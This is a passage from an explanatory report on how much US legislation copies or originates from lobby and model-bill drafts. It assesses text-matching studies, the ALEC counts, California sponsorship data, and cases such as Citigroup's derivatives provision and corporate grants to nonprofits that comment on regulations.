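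A compromise is to keep alignment but penalize a mismatch less when the two words are close in meaning. In *Text reuse and Paraphrase Detection with Semantical Smith-Waterman Local Alignment*, Furnas tested this on politicians' tweets and warned that exact matching may be better for legislation, where changing "shall" to "may" can turn a duty into an option. It is probably best to use embeddings to find candidate matches and then compare the exact wording. A current language model could also compare two bills and explain how they differ, but doing this for 225 million pairs would be expensive.

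### From shared wording to influence

A match between a bill and a lobby draft shows that they share wording, but not who wrote it first, and better matching doesn't solve this problem. *FindMyText* (2026), which presents a tool for finding text fragments in large collections of web pages, similarly describes its results as candidate instances of reuse and warns that shared fragments don't establish who owns a text.

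Dates are useful but not conclusive evidence of which text borrowed from which. Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, used alignment to trace the contents of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 federal health law. They point out that members of Congress sometimes introduce companion bills at the same time, and that a bill that later becomes law may have influenced other bills while it was pending. Even when one text clearly came earlier, both may derive from a third, like the abortion bills in Wisconsin and Louisiana.

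One section of the Affordable Care Act requires employers to give nursing mothers break time. Its wording matched a Senate bill by Jeff Merkley that had never left committee. Carolyn Maloney, who sponsored the identical House bill, wrote on her website that she and Merkley had got the provision into the law. The matching text alone made this likely, and her statement comes close to proving it. Drafting files or interviews with sponsors can provide the same kind of confirmation for state bills.

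Knowing the source doesn't show that the source changed the outcome. The Affordable Care Act's requirement to buy health insurance had conservative origins. Mitt Romney, who signed a similar requirement into law as governor of Massachusetts, traced the idea through Newt Gingrich to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Yet every Republican in Congress opposed the act, so Heritage's authorship of the idea is a poor guide to who wanted the law in 2010.

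A match also does not show that a policy is bad. The break-time provision, which helps nursing mothers, could score as high as the asbestos act, which delays payments to dying patients.

### Why text matching flags the wrong bills

Boilerplate is the main technical cause of false positives. Wilkerson and colleagues asked people to judge 3,400 matches involving the Affordable Care Act, and found that only about 16% contained a shared policy idea. A program trained on those judgments caught 97% of the shared ideas, but 35% of the matches it flagged were wrong, mostly because of boilerplate that the filter had missed. They then labeled another 2,000 matches to improve the filter. They also left some subjects, such as trade, out of their wider analysis of Congress. Members introduce hundreds of nearly identical trade bills to suspend import duties, which may differ only in the thickness of a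 textile fiber.

When bills share text from a uniform law such as the Uniform Commercial Code, the match is correct, but attributing it to a lobby is a mistake. The same applies to bills that many states pass to comply with a new federal law. Collections of model bills can encourage this mistake if users assume that every model comes from an interest group. Of the 1,846 models that Burgess and colleagues collected, 470 (about a quarter) came from the nonpartisan Council of State Governments.

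A model bill can also be based on an existing law. About two dozen states have passed "Stand Your Ground" laws, which protect people who use deadly force in self-defense. ALEC wrote and lobbied for a model bill based on Florida's existing statute. Text matching would find a strong match between the two, and a careless reader would conclude that Florida had copied ALEC. Laws in later states that match ALEC's text also match Florida's, so someone has to check whether their legislators were working with ALEC or had simply read Florida's statute. In either case, ALEC may well have made the law spread much faster, but we can't tell from the wording by how much.

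### Why text matching misses borrowed bills

Rewriting a lobby's draft is the easiest way to escape detection. Burgess and colleagues mention that some legislatures changed almost all of a model bill's text while keeping its concepts. To catch such cases, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin (2015), in *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, trained a classifier to recognize bills that share either the language or the underlying concepts of a business group's proposals. This finds more of the borrowing but makes attribution harder, because two legislators are far more likely to arrive independently at the same concept than at the same 200 words.

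Amendments can also hide borrowed text. The bill that became the Affordable Care Act started as six pages about mortgages for service members, and the Senate replaced them with 906 pages on health care. A researcher who compared only the introduced version with model bills would have missed all of the health care text. Wilkerson and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting every published version of each bill. Doing the same for 50 states takes much more work.

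Secret drafts are harder to trace. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's study depended on a leak of nearly 1,000 of the business group's proposals. When no draft leaks, LID has nothing to compare a bill with, and LobbyBack can help only if several states used the draft. This biases the sample of lobbying, because groups whose model bills are published or leaked will look more active than equally busy groups whose drafts stay private.

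One-off bills are even harder to trace. Suppose a company needs a single exemption from one state's tax code, and its lawyer writes a paragraph that a friendly legislator introduces under her own name. No other state has a reason to copy it, so LobbyBack finds no cluster. If the company never publishes the paragraph, LID has no model text to match it to, and neither tool can distinguish the bill from one the legislator wrote herself.

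## How much state law is copied from lobby drafts

Two teams have used text matching to count copied bills across the United States. Each found about 10,000, or roughly 1% of the bills it searched. In California, where official bill analyses name the outside group behind a bill, about 40% of bills have such a group. The percentages differ mostly because the counts measure different things.

### A count of models from many groups

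To count copied bills for the 2019 investigation, USA TODAY and The Arizona Republic obtained nearly 1 million bills from LegiScan, which tracks legislation in the states and Congress. Almost all of them were introduced between 2010 and October 15, 2018. According to the Center for Public Integrity, their partner, a dozen reporters then built a list of more than 2,100 model bills by searching groups' websites, reading news coverage and interviewing lobbyists and legislators.

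The computer compared a model bill with a state bill only when they shared a keyword, such as "guns" or "abortion." If it found a matching string of at least six words, it scored the pair out of 100 based on the length of the longest matching string, the number of matching strings of at least five words, and the number of at least ten words. The reporters counted only bills that scored at least 80. They found at least 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model bills, and more than 2,100 of those became law. They estimated that another 10,000 bills with lower scores had probably copied some of a model bill's text.

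According to the Center for Public Integrity, more than 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry, and over 80 of those limited people's ability to sue corporations. The reporters classified each bill by the main purpose or political leaning of the group that wrote the model. A bill that helped a company could therefore count as conservative rather than industry if a conservative think tank wrote the model. This probably happened with Right to Try, in which a hospital chain had a commercial interest, so the industry figure may be too low.

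The total of 10,000 copied bills overstates how many came from lobby drafts. It includes bills based on models from the nonpartisan Council of State Governments, and some of the copied bills would make it easier for members of the military to vote, for example. Industry and conservative groups wrote most of the models that legislators copied, and they accounted for an even larger share of the copied bills that became law.

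The total also counts the same proposal many times, so it represents fewer than 10,000 separate policies. After Arizona created school vouchers for students with disabilities in 2011, 19 other states debated 93 nearly identical proposals, and five of those states enacted one. Legislatures took up a model bill against the use of foreign law in court 53 times in eight years. Ordinary bills also come back year after year, so the repetition doesn't necessarily distort the percentage.

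### Two decades of ALEC bills

Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compared state legislation over a longer period with the model bills of a single group, ALEC. *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* estimates that legislators derived 10,370 introduced bills and 1,573 enacted bills from ALEC's proposals between 1995 and 2013, or about 0.8% of all bills introduced and 0.7% of all bills enacted.

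*Whose Bills?*, in Hertel-Fernandez's doctoral dissertation (2016), gives the fullest account of the design. He supplemented the leaked ALEC models with older ones from state legislative libraries and archives, including a collection of tobacco industry documents. He also gathered 312 models from two progressive groups to give the classifier clear examples of legislation that did not come from ALEC. The classifier then compared ALEC's models with about 2.4 million state bills and resolutions, using two- and three-word phrases and the topics each text covered.

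The text of enacted laws was not available electronically for eight states, including Virginia and Indiana. This gap is serious because Virginia enacted more ALEC bills in 1995 than any other state. An internal ALEC publication, which Hertel-Fernandez used in his 2014 article, lists 231 enactments of ALEC bills that year, including 21 in Virginia and 11 in Indiana.

ALEC's totals are generally higher than the text-matching count. ALEC claimed 826 introductions and 115 enactments for 2009, while text matching found an average of about 546 and 83 a year. ALEC has a reason to exaggerate, since it advertises its legislative record to companies as a "good investment." But legislators also hide their borrowing. Tommy Thompson, a Wisconsin legislator who became governor, recalled that he would bring home ideas from ALEC meetings, "disguise them a little bit," and declare them his own.

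ALEC's share of introduced bills rose from about 0.5% in 1995 to a peak of 1.3% in 2010, when its share of enacted bills also peaked, at 1.1%. Both shares fell after 2011, as ALEC came under public criticism. Legislators may have used fewer of its bills or disguised them more carefully.

### Why both counts are too low and cannot be added

Adding the two totals would count many bills twice. Both cover 2010 to 2013, when ALEC's bills were near their peak, and the reporters' list of model bills included ALEC's. The standards also differ. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin could count a bill that expressed an ALEC idea in new words, but the reporters would have missed it.

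Each total is a minimum for the use of outside drafts, since text matching misses drafts that stay private. The Center for Public Integrity also found tens of thousands of bills that shared wording with one another, but it traced the source in only dozens of cases. Some of the others may share only standard language. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* notes that most opioid bills contain the same standard definition of opioids. A shared definition would rarely lift a bill above the reporters' cutoff of 80, so such false matches probably inflate the 10,000 very little.

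Neither count extends past 2018. USA TODAY planned to keep searching new legislation, but the Center for Public Integrity closed in 2025, and its website is now an archive. More recently, researchers have asked narrower questions about who drafts bills.

### What 1% of bills amounts to

ALEC's bills became law at about the ordinary rate, since they make up about the same share of laws (0.7%) as of introduced bills (0.8%). Rounding alone could explain the difference. About 15% of ALEC's bills became law, compared with about 17% of all bills in Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's data. The 17% is based on the totals that the percentages imply, roughly 1.3 million introduced bills and 225,000 enacted ones.

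About 21% of the copied bills in the newspaper count, or 2,100, became law. The reporters did not publish a passage rate for all of the nearly 1 million bills they searched. If that rate was 17%, about 170,000 of those bills became law, and the copied ones made up about 1.2% of them.

An ordinary passage rate is weak evidence that lobbies lack power. Many ordinary bills are routine and meet no opposition, so an average rate is rather good for contested bills. If lobbying works as a subsidy to allies, as Hall and Deardorff argue, much of its effect comes earlier, when legislators decide which bills to introduce. Groups can also easily send the same draft to another state. An early ALEC director told companies that they had "50 shots," so losing in Kansas, Nebraska and Texas was not a total failure.

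A small share of laws can also have large effects. In the mid-1990s, the energy company Enron led an ALEC task force that drafted model legislation to deregulate state electricity markets. Between 1997 and 2000, 24 states adopted some form of deregulation. Even if all of those laws had come from the model, they would be a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands that states enact over two decades.

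*Whose Bills?* estimates that raising ALEC's share of a state's enacted bills from 0% to 2% increases the share of income going to the top 10% of earners by 0.4 percentage points in the long run (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.7). It finds no discernible effect on the share of the top 1%. The estimate compares each state with itself over time and adjusts for union membership and party control. As a check, Hertel-Fernandez tested ALEC bills that legislators had merely introduced and found no link to inequality, which suggests that having a business-friendly legislature is not the whole explanation. But a legislature that enacts several ALEC bills in a year probably enacts other conservative laws that year too, and the check can't separate their effects from those of the ALEC bills.

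### Outside sponsors in California

In most states, and in this report so far, a bill's sponsor is the legislator who introduces it. In California, that legislator is called the bill's "author," and "sponsor" can mean an outside person or organization that wrote the bill and found a legislator to introduce it. State law doesn't require anyone to name these sponsors, but legislative staff customarily name them in their analyses of each bill. The tobacco company R.J. Reynolds, for example, is listed as the sponsor of a bill from the 2001–02 session.

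In *Groups as Lawmakers* (2022), the political scientist Mary Kroeger used these analyses to study bills from 1993 to 2014. She found that 40% of the bills introduced, and over 60% of those that became law, had an outside sponsor. A 2010 San Jose Mercury News investigation, excerpted in the Columbia Journalism Review, reported that outside interests sponsored more than 1,800 bills in the 2007–08 session, about 39% of the total, and that these bills made up 60% of the laws passed.

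Sponsored bills make up a larger share of laws than of bills because they pass more often. California Healthline's *Lobbyists Sponsor Almost 40% of Bills in Calif. Legislature* reports that about half of them became law in 2007–08, compared with about 20% of other bills. At those rates, out of every 100 bills, the 39 sponsored ones would produce about 19.5 laws and the other 61 about 12, so sponsored bills would account for roughly 62% of the laws. KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* later misstated the Mercury News result as a 60% success rate for sponsored bills. Its own figures for 2013–14 also show sponsored bills passing more often, with 67% becoming law compared with 43% of all bills.

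Kroeger matched sponsored bills with similar unsponsored ones and found that the sponsored bills were still more likely to pass. It is hard to know how much of this advantage the sponsor creates. A sponsor can supply witnesses and lobby for votes, but it can also choose proposals that were likely to pass anyway. Either explanation could account for the contrast with ALEC's bills, which passed at about the ordinary rate. A California bill with a named sponsor has a group working for it, whereas a legislator can copy an old ALEC model without ALEC's involvement.

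Business groups are a minority of these sponsors. More than 500 of the sponsored bills in 2007–08 came from private industries and their trade groups, according to a reprint of the Mercury News story in the Red Bluff Daily News. That is a little over a quarter of the sponsored bills and about 11% of all bills. Lake Tahoe News' *Interest groups often write legislation* reports that labor unions and liberal public interest groups were the most common sponsors in the 2011–12 session. Local governments and state agencies were also frequent sponsors, though a state agency that asks for a correction to its own statute is not really a lobby in the usual sense.

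Sponsorship and copying give such different percentages for several reasons:

- A bill analysis can name a sponsor whose draft nobody else has seen.
- A sponsored bill may not contain an outside draft at all. KQED's *Details Hidden on Legislative Lawyers Drafting Bills for Influential Groups* reports that the legislature's own lawyers unofficially draft bills for interest groups, at public expense.
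- The sponsor stays on the bill analysis even if staff or committees rewrite the text.

The following table sets the counts side by side. The newspaper count's share of laws is an estimate that assumes a 17% passage rate.

| Count | Bills covered | What it counts | Share of introduced bills | Share of enacted laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA TODAY and The Arizona Republic | States and Congress, mostly 2010–2018 | Bills copied almost entirely from one of 2,100 models | About 1% | About 1.2% |
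| Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin | States, 1995–2013 | Bills that share wording or concepts with ALEC models | About 0.8% | About 0.7% |
| Kroeger | California, 1993–2014 | Bills with a named outside sponsor | 40% | Over 60% |

California's records miss some sponsors too. Lake Tahoe News mentions bills that staff failed to flag, bills that were completely rewritten in a session's final days, and legislators who were reluctant to call a bill sponsored. Publicity seems to have made this worse. Outside groups sponsored almost 40% of bills in 2009–10, according to a later Mercury News story in the Columbia Journalism Review, but analyses listed a sponsor for only 27% in 2011–12. Such a large drop in two years is more likely to reflect less disclosure than less sponsorship. Legislative staff and lobbyists told KQED that the newspaper's 2010 series was a turning point for disclosure.

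### An estimate of the copied share

The best estimate from these counts is that between 1% and 2.5% of the laws states enacted in the 2010s copied substantial text from a known model bill. The lower figure counts only the 2,100 enacted copies that scored at least 80. The higher figure assumes that the other 10,000 likely copies passed at the same rate, for a total of about 4,200 out of 170,000 laws. Some of the model bills came from nonpartisan bodies, so the share copied from known lobby drafts is somewhat smaller.

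The share of laws that began with an outside group's request or draft must be much larger, but only California has a good measure of it. In the 2007–08 session there, if industry-sponsored bills passed as often as other sponsored bills, about 250 became law, or roughly one law in six. That is probably the most useful single figure for someone worried about business influence, though other states and sessions may differ.

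These estimates cover newly enacted laws. A state's code also contains provisions that legislatures enacted generations ago, and none of the estimates measures what share of the whole code came from outside drafts. So an AI developer who trains a system on current statutes can't assume that either 1% or 60% of the text came from lobbies.

Legislators can also borrow from one another. *Model Bills, State Imitation, and the Political Safeguards of Federalism* (2022), which Kroeger wrote with Timothy Callaghan and Andrew Karch, compared more than 1,000 model bills with over 2,400 state bills that challenged 12 national policies. Legislators were more likely to develop a bill internally or rely on another state's bill than to use a model. This is good evidence that model bills are not the normal source of legislation, even in partisan fights that attract national advocacy groups, where one would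 expect to find them. The comparison may understate their reach, however, because the other state could have taken its text from a model.

### The subjects with the most copying

Even if states copy little on average, one group's wording can dominate the laws on a particular subject. *How states plagiarize interest group model bills on many issues* (Jansa and Garrett, 2015) describes this pattern in limits on insurance coverage for abortion and in "Stand Your Ground" laws. The researchers scored the similarity of the enacted laws and the relevant model bills, then drew a network linking each state to the text its law most resembled. On abortion coverage, the most central text in the network was a model bill from Americans United for Life, an anti-abortion group. On self-defense, it was ALEC's model bill.

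When a model bill is itself based on an earlier statute, comparing a law with both can help show which one its drafters used. Oklahoma's 2011 self-defense law scored 0.948 for similarity to ALEC's model, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) later put the Oklahoma law's similarity to Florida's original law at 0.88. Oklahoma's drafters therefore probably worked from ALEC's version, although differences in how the researchers prepared the texts could explain part of the gap.

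ALEC's bills cluster by subject as well. Health care and education account for 47% of the introductions that Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin found and 53% of the enactments. ALEC may have focused on those subjects because they dominate state budgets. The share of bills enacted varied more by subject than the number introduced. Legislators introduced 373 ALEC bills on labor unions but enacted only 15, or 4%. On finance they enacted 72 of 229, or 31%. These rates are too low, because the count includes introductions from states whose enacted laws were missing, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The difference may exist because bills against unions face an organized opponent in almost every capitol, while bills on financial rules often don't.

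### Which legislatures copy

In a 2014 article, Hertel-Fernandez tested whether states enact more ALEC bills when they have less legislative capacity, meaning the time, staff and money to develop their own policy. He compared 49 states using ALEC's list of enactments and a survey of state legislators, both from 1995. (Kentucky's legislature did not meet that year.) The median state enacted three ALEC bills. His model predicts 14 for a state whose legislators spent the least time on policy relative to campaigning and constituent work, and about two for a state whose legislators spent the most. It predicts eight for the most conservative state government and three for the most liberal.

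He also argues that low capacity matters most where legislators are already conservative, though the evidence for this is weaker. The predicted gap between the least and most professional legislatures is eleven bills in the most conservative state and only three in the most liberal one. But the statistical model estimates proportional effects, so the same effect produces a bigger gap where ALEC bills are already more common. The term that tests whether the combination has an extra effect is 0.008, with a standard error of 0.049, which is no evidence that it does.

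*Copy and Paste Lawmaking* extends the argument about capacity beyond ALEC. It covers nearly 400 bills that enacted 12 policies between 1982 and 2014, half of which had a known model bill. For each law, Hansen and colleagues found the most similar law from a state that had acted earlier and scored the match from 0 to 100. They predicted that laws from California, which has the most professional legislature, would score 14 to 21 points lower than laws from New Hampshire, which has the least professional, depending on the measure of professionalism. Having a model bill raised scores by about nine points, but more professional legislatures copied less with or without one.

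Staff spending seems to be the main reason, though the evidence is shaky. When the researchers tested staff spending, session length and salaries together, only staff spending had a statistically significant effect, and it lost significance under a more cautious method. The mechanism is still plausible. In 2014, Missouri's governor vetoed a bill that cited the wrong federal statute. Legislators had copied the error from an ALEC model, and a larger staff might have caught it.

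The researchers chose the 12 policies from those that had already spread between states, so they are not a random sample of state law. Any two laws on the same subject will share some vocabulary, so the average score of 63 does not mean that 63% of the text was copied.

California has the most professional legislature in the country, so *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* predicts that it will copy the least, yet outside groups sponsor a large part of its legislation. The political scientist Lynda Powell has argued that interest groups should have more influence in professional legislatures, because the seats are worth more and campaigns for them cost more. Well-staffed legislators may also rewrite a group's draft but keep its policy. If so, text matching makes professional legislatures look more independent than they are.

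Recent work still suggests that legislative capacity protects against interest group influence. Kroeger, Alex Garlick and Paige Pellaton studied Proposition 140, a 1990 ballot measure that imposed term limits on California's legislators and cut the legislature's budget. Their 2024 article, *Legislative capacity limits interest group influence*, reaches the conclusion stated in its title. A high level of sponsorship in California is compatible with this, since it might have been lower without the cuts.

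### New members and old hands

The research on individual legislators is less consistent. In ten states with usable records for 1995, Hertel-Fernandez found that ALEC's bills came disproportionately from conservatives, Republicans and junior members without leadership posts. He told the 2019 investigation's reporters that junior members may know they are pro-business without knowing what that means for particular bills. *Groups as Lawmakers* similarly found that California legislators used fewer group bills as they gained experience. But Jansa and Garrett report that Kroeger, using a different method of detecting copied text, found that legislators with more experience and more resources were more likely to introduce ALEC's models. Her findings agreed with Hertel-Fernandez's only in that conservatives used the models more.

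Part of the conflict may come from confusing bills introduced with bills enacted. In 1995, legislators introduced 41 ALEC bills in California, more than in any other state except Illinois, but California was among the states that enacted the fewest. Legislators with ample staff can introduce many bills of every kind, including ALEC's, but their colleagues and committees also have the staff to examine and reject them. Legislators with few staff may introduce fewer ALEC bills, but more of them pass.

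Relationships may also affect how much legislators copy. Hertel-Fernandez describes ALEC as approaching legislators when they are first elected and then building social ties at events every year. New members need ready-made bills the most, but a conservative who has attended the meetings for a decade knows more of the people who write them. These two effects work against each other, so whether new or long-serving members copy more could easily differ between states and periods.

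## Influence that leaves no copied text

Researchers can count copied or sponsored bills only if they have a known draft to compare with the bill or an official who names the group behind it. But a group can also get one sentence into a long bill, shape what a legislator's staff believe about voters, win over the agency that applies a law, or stop a bill from passing. The evidence on these methods comes mostly from Congress and federal agencies, so it is only a rough guide to the states.

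### Requests that became amendments

While the Senate Finance Committee was working on health reform in 2009, nearly 900 interest groups sent it written comments. Political scientist Amy McKay checked which of them got what they asked for. According to the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*, she compared the preferences of 866 groups with 564 amendments that senators offered in committee, partly with plagiarism-detection software. She also collected data on the lobbyists' campaign contributions and on fundraising events. Because the groups made their requests in writing, McKay didn't have to guess who wanted a provision. Working that out is often the hardest step when researchers match one bill with another.

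Groups that contributed to campaigns had more success, and the link was especially strong for amendments in committee. In *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators*, McKay found that lobbyists who hosted fundraisers for the committee's members were four times more likely than other lobbyists to have their requests introduced as amendments.

McKay called this "the strongest statistical evidence I have ever seen" of lobbyists influencing policy. It is strong evidence that money and amendments are correlated, but weaker evidence that the money caused the amendments. Lobbyists mostly work with their allies and presumably host fundraisers for them too, so those legislators might have introduced the amendments anyway. An introduced amendment may also fail. If, hypothetically, 3% of requests from other lobbyists became amendments, a fourfold increase would still leave 88% of requests from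 lobbyists who hosted fundraisers unmet.

*Buying Amendments?* (2019), McKay's article on the contributions, calls such provisions "micro-legislation" in its subtitle. She theorizes that contributions work best when a single legislator can deliver a private benefit without attracting bad publicity. If she is right, the provisions that money helps obtain are mostly in places where voters are unlikely to look. This makes it hard to sort statutes into lobbied and unlobbied ones, because a law with wide public support can contain a paragraph that only one company wanted.

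### A bank's draft in a spending law

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 had a "push-out rule" that required banks to move certain derivatives trades into separate units without federal deposit insurance. In 2013, the House took up a bill to exempt most of those trades. NHPR's *When Lobbyists Literally Write The Bill* (2013) reports that 70 of the bill's 85 lines reflected language from Citigroup's lobbyists. Two paragraphs matched the bank's draft except that lawmakers had made two words plural. Text matching would have easily detected this copying, but only because The New York Times and Mother Jones had obtained the draft. Lobbyists don't have to disclose what they write for legislators.

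The bill passed the House by 292 to 122, but Mother Jones' *House Passes Bill Written by Citigroup Lobbyists* (2013) gave it little chance in the Senate and noted that the Obama administration opposed it. Its wording still became law in December 2014, when President Obama signed a large appropriations act. Howard (2015), a deputy general counsel at Citigroup, confirmed in a letter to two members of Congress that section 630 of the act contained the identical language. Because a president has to accept or reject an appropriations act as a whole, Obama's signature is hardly evidence of what he thought about derivatives, and the same is true of the votes of the members who supported the act.

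Citigroup's authorship doesn't make the change bad policy. Howard points out in his letter that Congress had added the push-out rule at the last minute with little debate, and that the Federal Reserve and Barney Frank, who co-wrote Dodd-Frank, had criticized it. Frank called it "unnecessary." Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, testified that it was "not evident" why the rule made a company as a whole safer. Howard had an obvious interest in choosing these quotations, and his timeline of the bill's progress leaves out Citigroup's draft. But someone could reasonably believe both that a bank wrote the provision and that a well-informed legislature would have passed something like it.

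The House vote also offers rare evidence of how legislators respond when they learn who wrote a bill. The Financial Services Committee had approved the bill 53 to 6 in May 2013. Daniel Kildee, a Democrat who voted for it in committee, said nobody had told him about Citigroup's role, and he voted against it on the House floor. By Mother Jones's count, three of the bill's 53 committee supporters, all Democrats, switched to no after press coverage of Citigroup's role and a campaign by progressive members.

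Nick Allard, a longtime lobbyist, told NHPR that a member who proposes a text is responsible for it, wherever it came from. Most members stood by their votes, but that may not support his view, because a House aide gave the Times another reason to vote for the bill. The aide called it "a free vote": Republicans could pass the bill by themselves, so vulnerable Democrats might as well join them and collect industry money for their campaigns. A vote like that is poor evidence of what the member thinks is right, even if the member knows exactly who wrote the bill.

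### Who drafts federal statutes

Bressman and Gluck surveyed 137 congressional drafters for *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*. *The Origins of Legislation* (Sitaraman, 2015) cites their finding that staff attributed 34% of first drafts to outside groups and policy experts and 25% to the White House and federal agencies, which would leave about 41% for Congress itself. These figures are staff members' impressions, not counts of bills. The 34% also includes people who aren't lobbyists, such as Jeannie Suk, a Harvard law professor who reportedly helped write a bill to protect fashion designs.

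Other research gives professional drafters a larger role. According to *The Congressional Bureaucracy*, nonpartisan lawyers in the Offices of the Legislative Counsel draft most federal legislation. Shobe (2014) argues that Congress used to draft statutes poorly but now has professionals who research them carefully and write them clearly, though he adds that "countless lobbyists" help oversee the process. Nourse and Schacter interviewed people involved in drafting at the Senate Judiciary Committee and concluded that staffers, lobbyists and professional drafters, rather than elected members, write the laws.

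These accounts are compatible if the first draft and the final wording come from different people. Bressman and Gluck found a divide between the staff who help members make policy and the professional drafters who often write the text. Sitaraman explains that a member's office can give Legislative Counsel a policy goal to turn into a bill, ask it to revise an existing draft, or bypass it. Revisions by Legislative Counsel's lawyers can hide a lobby's draft from text matching, as rewriting by state legislators can.

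Sometimes an industry influences a law through an official draft. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the FDA's review of new drugs, and the agency has had to meet performance goals that it negotiates with the industry. To renew the arrangement in 2012, the FDA met frequently with companies and other interested groups to agree on fees, goals and the wording of the law. The secretary of health then sent draft legislation to Congress. Anyone who traced the statute's wording to its source would correctly identify a federal agency, but might miss the companies that had negotiated the terms. The process was still much more open than Citigroup's, because the FDA posted the draft agreement on its website before the legislation went to Congress.

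Bressman and Gluck report that drafters repeatedly rewrite bills to get a better cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, so some statutory wording has nothing to do with lobbies or values. One drafter said he couldn't add a catch-all term to a list, even if the list wasn't meant to be complete, because the term would raise the estimate. A system would be wrong to treat such a list as society's considered view of who deserves help, but the error wouldn't count as preference import, because statutes written under perfectly fair influence would have the same gaps.

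Interest groups can also affect legislation without supplying any text. For *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress*, Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed senior congressional staff and found that they systematically misjudged constituents' opinions. Staff who relied more on conservative and business groups for policy information had more skewed perceptions. The causation might partly run the other way, because a staffer who already thinks the district is conservative may prefer to hear from conservative groups. In either case, the finding is a serious problem for Nay's premise that legislators know citizens' attitudes better than polls do. A legislator could sincerely try to follow voters' views while relying on a lobby's account of them.

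### Companies, charities and regulators

Statutes often leave the details to agencies. To make a rule, a federal agency generally has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them. It then publishes the final rule with a discussion of the arguments it received. In *Hall of Mirrors*, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021) studied comments from 2003 to 2016 and tax records of donations by large companies' foundations to find out whether companies use charitable grants to gain apparently independent support.

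In the year after a company's foundation gave money to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the company. Its comments were also slightly closer in content to the company's than other nonprofits' comments were, by about 3% to 7% of a standard deviation depending on the comparison. To check that this wasn't just a shared style, the researchers subtracted each organization's usual vocabulary and still found the similarity. They also tested whether grantees were using the company's terms to argue against it, and found no sign of that.

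The researchers then compared companies that commented on the same rule. The agency's discussion reflected a company's arguments more closely, by 16% of a standard deviation, when a recent grantee of the company also commented. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, that would move a company from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Agencies that usually name commenters also cited these companies about 33% more often. With all agencies included, the estimates for citations were much smaller, and some were no longer statistically significant.

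Wells Fargo objected that a proposed rule on speculative trading seemed to require analysis of every transaction. The Black Economic Council, which had recently received a grant from the bank, also complained that the rule was too complex. In the final version, regulators replaced "purchase or sale" with a reference to a trading desk's "underwriting position," explaining that commenters had been confused. A change of a few words can matter a great deal to a bank, but software that looks for long copied passages would be very unlikely to detect it. The case doesn't prove that the grant, or even the bank's comment, caused the change, since several other commenters had raised the same concern.

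Bertrand and colleagues compared comments with the agency's discussion of the rules because the rules themselves use different language and sometimes change by only a word. A closer match therefore shows that the company got the agency's attention, and perhaps that it influenced the rule. Companies might also work harder on the rules for which they recruit allies. Accounting for each company's spending on lobbying the agency barely changed the estimate, but spending is an imperfect measure of effort.

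The grants can mislead a regulator even if they don't change anyone's mind. In the worst case, nonprofits sell their opinions. Bertrand and colleagues also consider a more innocent possibility, in which a company finds nonprofits that already agree with it and pays them to say so. A regulator who doesn't know about the grant will still treat the nonprofit's comment as independent confirmation. This is the same mistake as counting 12 copies of the asbestos act as 12 separate judgments, except that the shared source is a donation and the texts can differ completely.

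The practice may be common. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that political motives may account for 6.3% of large companies' charitable giving. That would be two and a half times what the companies' political action committees contribute each year. Without disclosure requirements, voters have little chance of noticing the practice.

### What a classifier learns from lobbied bills

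Lobbying often leaves no copied passage, but it may leave subtler patterns that a computer can learn. Slobozhan, Ormosi and Sharma (2020), in *Which bills are lobbied?*, collected about 103,000 bills from Congress. Lobbying records listed a little over half of them, and the researchers treated the rest as not lobbied. They trained several programs to predict from a bill's text which group it belonged to. One of the best was a simple statistical model that gives each word or two-word phrase a weight and adds up the weights of those in a bill. It counts a word or phrase more heavily if it appears often in that bill but rarely in others.

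The model classified 78% of new bills correctly, compared with about 53% for guessing "lobbied" every time. When Slobozhan and colleagues compared only bills with at least 10 instances of lobbying against those with none, accuracy rose to about 86%, and with at least 50 it reached about 88%. They interpret the rise as a sign that intensive lobbying makes bills more distinctive, reasoning that the companies with the most to gain lobby the hardest and win special provisions with recognizable wording.

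The results don't establish this, because lobbyists choose which bills to work on. Health bills interest hospitals, insurers and drug companies before anyone changes their wording. In the researchers' data, about 67% of health bills had been lobbied, compared with 10% of commemorations, such as bills honoring a person or an anniversary. A program could do fairly well just by recognizing a bill's subject. It would also do better on heavily lobbied bills if those were concentrated in fewer subjects, whether or not the lobbying had any effect.

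The published counts allow a rough test of this. Suppose a program uses only a bill's subject, one of 34 broad categories, and predicts "lobbied" whenever most bills in that category were lobbied. It would be right about 63% of the time. Subject alone therefore accounts for about 10 of the 25 percentage points by which the real model beats always giving the same answer. Finer distinctions, such as between flood insurance and other insurance, would probably explain more of the gap.

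The model's most useful words also suggest that it mostly learned what attracts lobbyists. They include "flood insurance," "cancer screening" and "ammunition," along with the names of sponsors such as Murphy and Reed, which lobbyists didn't insert into the bills. Slobozhan and colleagues note that words such as "patent" and "exception" might indicate protection from competition, but a bill about patents has to mention patents even if it aims to weaken them.

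The labels don't distinguish supporters from opponents either. A bill with 50 instances of lobbying may be one that an industry wrote or one that it tried to defeat. To show that lobbying changed a bill's text, researchers would need to compare versions from before and after the lobbying, or follow particular requests as McKay did.

Slobozhan and colleagues also ran the model on bills with no record of lobbying, and it gave many of them a high probability of having been lobbied. They suggest that some lobbying may have gone unreported, or that legislators designed these bills to resemble lobbied ones. That may be partly true, but the model would also flag an energy bill that no one lobbied on because everyone expected it to fail.

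### When a blocked bill leaves no law

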